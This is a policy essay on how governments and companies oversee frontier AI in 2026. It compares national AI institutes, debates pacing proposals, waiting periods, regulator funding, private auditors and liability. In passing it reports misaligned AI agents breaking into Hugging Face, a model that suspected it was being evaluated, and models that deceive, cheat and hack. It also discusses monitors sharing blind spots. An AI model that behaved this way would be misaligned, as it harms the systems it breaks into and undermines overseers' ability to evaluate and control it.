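The UK took nearly the opposite approach, giving its institute more money and freedom but no power to compel developers. The AI Security Institute began with £100 million, over twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer. The government freed it from many usual civil service procedures. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, compared it to "great startups within government".

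| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | €46.5 million at the start | £100 million at the start; now about $80 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Access to models | Can compel it | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Power over a dangerous model | Can order its withdrawal from the EU market | None | None, but its parent department controls exports |

The institute has used its access well. Its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 showed how often the model suspected it was being evaluated, and its testers reported a Claude break-in separate from Anthropic's four cases. It could do this because it had skilled staff and the developer was willing to give them access.

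But a developer can withdraw voluntary access at any time. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic gave the institute no access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it in September. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive promised to put outside evaluators inside the company. Martino Lena accepts that Anthropic could have made either decision in good faith, but she objects to a system in which safety depends on a company's good faith. The interruption was short, because the institute got to test the next version, but at the rate Anthropic releases models, even one missed release leaves a gap of several months in what the government knows.

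### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US body is much smaller and less stable. It is part of the Commerce Department, which created it under President Biden. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

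FedScoop reports that the centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose more than 500-fold. The think tank IFP estimated that the tasks the government has given the centre would cost up to $84 million, about eight times its budget. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed raising the budget to $100 million and cited the Hugging Face incident as a sign of how urgent the centre's work had become.

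The centre also has no permanent head. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is filling in. The centre can still do good technical work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that many people credit it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

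NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's latest mandate, under which it signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of abilities that could threaten national security. It is supposed to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The list omits loss of control, the danger that the summer's incidents made most visible. The centre must also protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar mix of duties until Congress separated them.

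The public has also learned less from the centre in 2026. In June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let the centre resume publishing its evaluations (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), and more questions from Congress followed in August. The centre's web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, so the pause in publication may mainly affect American models. Officials can still use an unpublished evaluation, but investors, customers and other evaluators cannot use or check it.

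In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry disliked. Others hoped that working closer to the president would bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since an adviser close to the president may have more influence but less freedom to publish unwelcome results.

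Defending the administration's record, the White House told the Associated Press that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks, and would keep the United States in the lead. A task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). At the recent rate, about two record-breaking models would appear in that time.

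In September Trump also asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply. Voluntary agreements are faster to set up and easier to change than a law like the AI Act, but this pact hands oversight back to company safety teams that are already struggling to keep up.

### The export-control action of June 2026

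The US government can nevertheless move very fast. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it was taking its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). Anthropic withdrew the models for all users, presumably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality.

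The order reportedly followed a test by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. The researchers found that they could get Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and took the result to the White House. Some reports suggest they told Anthropic first. Amazon sells rival models, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome, but it also stood to lose money on its Anthropic shares.

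The government's own AI centre seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and the centre's director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence. It attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

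Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability to find such flaws a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, pointed out that companies use these models to find flaws in their own software, so the ban hurt defenders as well as attackers. If rival models could find the same vulnerabilities, the order did little to stop attackers. Anthropic and security companies had business reasons to play down the risk, but the government published no evidence that would let others judge it.

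Safety may not have been the only motive for the June order. The government had blacklisted Anthropic in March after a dispute over military use of Claude, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, celebrated the order as proof that the blacklisting had been right. The cloud analyst David Linthicum expected the two sides to settle their dispute within 48 hours and to clash again six weeks later. By November, Anthropic had released a newer version of Fable.

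The episode shows that a government can stop the sale of a model even when law-making is slow. The Commerce Department used an existing power, a few senior people made the decision, and nobody had to publish a standard or wait for the company's reply. The same features made it a poor example of oversight. By contrast, when the FAA grounded ValuJet in 1996, it acted on about 2,000 inspections and could tell the airline what to fix. Wysopal said of the June decision that there was "nothing open and public about how we are determining this". A developer that does not know why the government banned its model cannot tell how to make the next one acceptable. Linthicum thought OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of a similar order.

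The order also affected only who could use the models. It did not stop Anthropic from training new models or using its existing ones for research, activities that the AI Act's exemption may also protect.

In August a group of senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to AI models. In their letter, the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they argued that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating frontier models needs a statutory basis. They thought clear standards would encourage companies to build and use trusted American models while letting the government act quickly against a genuine risk.

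## Proposals to slow AI development, fund oversight or automate it

Since the summer of 2026, many of the calls for stronger oversight have come from employees and executives of AI companies, who want governments to help slow the companies down. Others would rather give overseers more money, license private inspectors or use AI to do the checking. Some doubt that governments should write special rules for AI this early.

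### The employees' letter and Amodei's first essay

On 28 July, employees of frontier AI developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories warned that developers might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

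The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They asked only for the ability to carry out a slowdown, not for an immediate one. One signatory commented that this would work only internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet's computers and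 cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers have something to study. He believes even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger.

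### What Amodei would put into law

Amodei outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. Developers would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has done with METR. The government could also block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, if it followed a defined procedure.

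The most unusual part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to keep people involved in AI development, which might otherwise continue from one generation to the next without them.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its main reasons, quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, were to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. According to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no security incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it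 if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a different plan on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before passing each limit. The plan depends on measuring intelligence well above the human level, but the best tests are already saturated.

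### How a waiting period could work

A waiting period is easy to evade unless an outsider knows when it began. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of a model. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. The period would initially be 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early to deal with a specific incident, such as harm from an older model that the new one could stop.

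The developer could keep training the model during the wait. Banning that too would allow more time, but it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The rule would also need a way to decide which models are capable enough to be covered, and a penalty for developers that wrongly claim theirs are not.

A waiting period ends on a set date unless someone extends it, whereas the 1973 limit on reactor size depended on operating experience. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report also came out more than 90 days after the report's cut-off date. But a review might take less time if embedded evaluators are already at work when the wait begins.

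### How much time the proposals would buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models how quickly AI might automate its own development. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the group's modelling to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposals. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses its latest model to estimate how much such a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

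| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
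| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimates for waiting periods assume that developers keep observing the waits as AI speeds up. The estimate for the 60- to 90-day wait also assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Because both analyses rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, their agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are right.

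The training delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but doubling the figure would still give a delay of less than a week. Waiting periods have a larger effect because they recur with each generation, but the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about two days. At that ratio, a wait of nearly six months would be needed to gain one year, the lower end of what Amodei hoped for.

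Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is probably right that it is a significant competitive setback for Anthropic, and Lifland is probably right that it has little effect on when AI becomes dangerous. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make the next model harder to steal and better behaved. The embedded METR team could assess this in January, and its findings would be a better measure of the delay's value than the number of weeks.

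Some critics consider this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic's offer is like slowing down to 85. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, much longer than the US lead over China.

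Amodei replies that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and delay would postpone great benefits. Whether a short slowdown is enough depends mostly on how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei's plan is reasonable if a year or two of focused research would solve most of the problem, although his proposed wait would need to be longer. If the research would take a decade, the plan would make little difference without an agreement with China.

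Lifland would also rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block individual models. He agrees that the government should have the power to block models, but doing so means judging how dangerous each one is, and he expects constant disputes. An overseer can enforce a cap by counting, as with N26's growth cap. But companies would have to let someone see how they divide their computing power between research and other work. Anthropic withdrew from a similar check during METR's November assessment.

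If a slowdown succeeded, measures of capability, such as Epoch AI's index, would fall below their earlier trend, and developers would report problems they found and fixed during the extra time. If capability slowed but nobody found or fixed anything, the slowdown would only have postponed the risk.

### Regulatory capture and the law against collusion

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. If compliance cost $10 million a year, Anthropic could cover it with about 80 minutes of revenue at its third-quarter rate, but a start-up might have to close.

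Supporters of regulation often answer this charge by defending their motives. O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he believes everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He may well be right, but a sincere person can still support a rule that shuts out competitors.

A better answer is that the rules would apply to frontier developers. According to an essay in Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should reduce the burden on smaller companies that are not at the frontier. A waiting period would also fall hardest on the companies with the strongest models. The objection would be much stronger if lawmakers set the threshold low enough to cover a hospital's customised chatbot. But leaving out small models has a drawback, since safety advocates have long worried about models that users can download and strip of their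 safeguards.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks argued in September that AI companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down. Anthropic's delay partly supports him. But a company that stops alone mainly lets its rivals overtake it. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking every developer to pause training for six months, and none did.

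AI companies could agree to slow development together, but that might be illegal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that US law usually treats an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. Even if a court considered the purpose, safety might not be an acceptable defence. The Supreme Court once rejected a claim by an engineers' association that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damages.

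The legal risk depends on the design of the agreement. If each company decides for itself when to stop, the risk is low, but nobody can rely on the others. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests its models and triggers the pauses, this is easier to defend. A direct agreement with notification, verification and penalties is the riskiest, although those features would make it work. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Sacks is right that one company can slow itself down, but a reliable slowdown across the industry probably needs the government's help.

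### Fees and better pay for public overseers

Governments could expand the bodies that oversee AI developers instead of slowing the developers down. The FDA's experience suggests that user fees can clear a backlog and pay for steady growth in staff. AI companies could easily afford such fees. A fee of 0.1% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue, at its third-quarter 2026 level, would raise about $107 million a year, more than ten times the budget of the US government's AI centre.

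A fee tied to revenue would also grow with the companies, unlike a budget that legislators must increase each year. But revenue doesn't measure how much work overseers have to do. A developer could build a dangerous model, use it only for its own research and owe nothing extra, so a fee for each frontier model or for the computing power a company uses might be better.

The main risk of funding oversight through company fees is that the regulator comes to depend on the companies that pay them. The FDA's early drug fees did not pay for investigations or for monitoring after release. A fee law for AI should pay for both from the beginning, since companies would be less eager to fund them than faster reviews.

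Money alone may not attract the right staff, since AI developers can offer more than almost any government. Special rules can help, such as the freedom from civil service procedures that the UK gave its AI Security Institute. If a government offers higher pay, it should do so within the public body itself. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board compromised its independence when it moved its examiners onto an industry-owned payroll.

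Drug companies supported fees partly because they could not sell a drug until the FDA had reviewed it. AI developers have no such reason to want a well-staffed regulator. A waiting period that ended only when reviewers finished would give them one, but it would also make a shortage of reviewers much more harmful.

Good evidence of success would be that the overseer can repeat a developer's main tests, finds serious problems the developer missed, and finishes before the next model replaces the one under review. A larger staff is the wrong measure, because the extra people might only read the documents that developers send them.

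### Licensed private regulators

Private companies might build regulatory capacity faster than a government can. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Hadfield is an academic, and Clark works at Anthropic. They first published the idea in 2019.

Under one proposal, the government would choose the result it wants and private regulators would find ways to achieve it. Its proponents think current approaches leave two gaps. Governments struggle to turn a general aim, such as preventing discrimination, into technical requirements for a complicated system. If they leave the details to industry, private companies end up making choices about values that voters and their representatives should make.

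For example, a government might set a maximum rate of fraudulent payments at banks that use AI. A private regulator would apply for a licence by showing that its methods can meet that target. Each bank would have to hire a licensed regulator. The regulator might require the bank to let its software regularly sample transactions and check how the bank's AI performs. The government would audit the private regulators against the target and could withdraw a licence. Competition should reward regulators that meet the target at lower cost.

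A private regulator could also work across borders, with a licence from each government. That would suit AI developers, whose models are available in many countries.

The approach works best when the government can count the bad outcomes. Fraudulent payments, for example, are common enough that a poor regulator would soon have worse figures than a good one. The approach is much harder to apply to catastrophes, which the government hopes will never happen. Ten private regulators could all have perfect records for years even if some of them were careless. The government would then have to judge their methods, which is the technical problem the market was supposed to solve.

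### Whether companies would choose lenient inspectors

A company that chooses its own regulator may prefer one that finds few problems. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested how serious this danger is in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each industrial plant had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its pollution. It found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were usually higher.

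For two years, the researchers changed the audit rules for some plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully and were far less likely to pass plants that broke the pollution limit. The plants also polluted less, which is the best reason to think that honest audits change what companies do.

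This is strong evidence against letting AI developers choose and pay their own inspectors without further safeguards. It is also encouraging, because changing the incentives worked without replacing private auditors with public ones. But repeating an evaluation is a less reliable way to catch a lenient one in AI than in emissions testing. An inspector can put a second instrument in the same chimney and measure in units everyone accepts, whereas two competent evaluators can study the same AI model and disagree about whether it is dangerous.

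How governments pay private regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model in which regulators choose how much effort to make and AI companies choose how safely to behave. Paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire, because if companies behave well whenever regulators are careful, careful regulators catch nobody and earn nothing extra. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding payment when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught, which requires the government to check some of their work itself.

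The frontier AI industry is also unusually small. If only a handful of developers need inspectors, losing one client could ruin an inspection company, and a developer could buy a start-up that became troublesome. Assigning inspectors at random would address the first problem, but it would weaken the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on to produce better methods.

American states have begun to try parts of the idea. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two laws that California's governor signed in September. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. A law that Illinois passed in July requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Annual audits will miss several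 generations of models, but they will create regular work for auditors and a record of findings.

To find out whether inspectors are lenient, a state could have a second team repeat a random sample of audits, then publish how often the results differed. If inspectors with generous results attracted more clients, the market would be rewarding leniency rather than accuracy.

### AI tools for regulators and auditors

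Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to build AI tools, partly because they doubt that governments will. An AI system could compare a developer's risk report with the underlying test results, search millions of records for unusual behaviour, or attack a test environment to see whether a model could escape.

Governments may be slow to use such tools. Lizka Vaintrob of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warned in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) that the US government was adopting AI more slowly than private companies. The gap could leave the government unable to deal with problems that AI causes. A regulator might take a year to buy a tool, and developers might have replaced it by then. Faster purchasing would help, but hasty adoption is also risky, especially if officials trust a tool before anyone has tested it.

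The tool may also share the flaws of the system it checks. Suppose a developer's software contains 1,000 faults and each AI checker misses 10% of them. If two checkers make unrelated mistakes, about 10 faults get past both. But if the checkers come from the same family of models, and half of the faults each one misses are ones that no model in the family can detect, about 53 get past both. A third checker from that family would still leave about 50, whereas three checkers that make unrelated mistakes would leave about 1.

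Besides using another company's model, a regulator could have human experts recheck a random sample of cases, including ones the software passed. It could also plant known faults to measure how many the software catches, but this only tests for kinds of fault that someone has already thought of.

A developer that rents tools to a regulator might also learn what the regulator is looking for, change the model or withdraw access. The regulator could mostly avoid these problems by running the model on its own computers, but it would need staff who can maintain the model.

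Even an excellent review tool helps little if other steps take most of the time. Suppose a regulator spends 6 months reviewing evidence, then 24 months consulting, deciding and defending its decision in court. Software that makes the review ten times as fast reduces the total from 30 months to about 25. Reviews were a bottleneck at Coinbase, but faster reviews would hardly have shortened the FCA's long delay in restricting Monzo.

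AI could also speed up parts of the decision, for instance by drafting an order or summarising thousands of public comments. But it can't decide how much risk the public should accept, and companies will still want time to reply. Regulators could save more time by agreeing in advance what they will do when a test gives a particular result.

A fair trial of these tools would test whether the software finds faults that people missed without passing many that people would have caught, and whether the regulator acts sooner as a result. Counting the documents that the software reads would not measure either outcome.

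### The case for liability over early rules

Some sceptics of early regulation accept that AI is dangerous but doubt that lawmakers can predict which rules will help. The Lawfare essay warns that many state and federal bills treat AI as a single, unchanging technology and use definitions that may not cover future models. The AI Act's first draft had this problem. Rules can also remain in force after they have served their purpose, as the 1973 limit on reactor size did for decades.

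Liability requires less prediction because courts act after harm has occurred. The victim can sue, and a court decides whether the company took reasonable care given what it knew at the time. What counts as reasonable can change as the technology does. A company such as Hugging Face could presumably sue over a break-in without waiting for an AI law, and the lawsuit might also force the developer to hand over internal records. Liability insurers could encourage caution before anything goes wrong by charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them.

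Liability works best for harms that are common, easy to trace and small enough for the company to pay for. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $50 billion a year, but the company can lose no more than its $500 billion, so its own expected loss is $5 billion a year. It would not pay $10 billion a year to remove the danger, even though doing so would prevent $50 billion a year in expected harm. Savings and loans with insured deposits had a similar incentive to gamble.

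Insurance doesn't fully solve this problem, because insurers also have limited money and no history of AI catastrophes to base prices on. Nuclear power faced the same difficulty. Private insurers would not cover the full cost of a severe accident, so Congress limited the industry's liability in 1957.

Lawsuits can also take years, during which a developer may release several generations of models. Waiting for harm before acting can make a technology harder to control, as the FDA found once millions of people used e-cigarettes.

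Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter rules than Congress does. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but thinks it cannot give companies strong enough incentives by itself.

Lawmakers can reduce the risk of locking in a bad rule by giving rules expiry dates, as Congress did with the FDA's five-year drug fee law, though companies then get a regular chance to bargain over the terms. Rules that expire after one or two years might suit AI better, but developers could then wait for unwelcome ones to lapse.

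Insurance prices would give an early sign of whether liability works. Liability would be preventing harm as well as compensating for it if insurers offered developers substantial cover, charged less when outside evaluators had confirmed their safety practices, and developers adopted those practices to save money. But if insurers excluded the worst AI risks from their policies, developers would have little financial reason to prevent the disasters that worry Amodei most.
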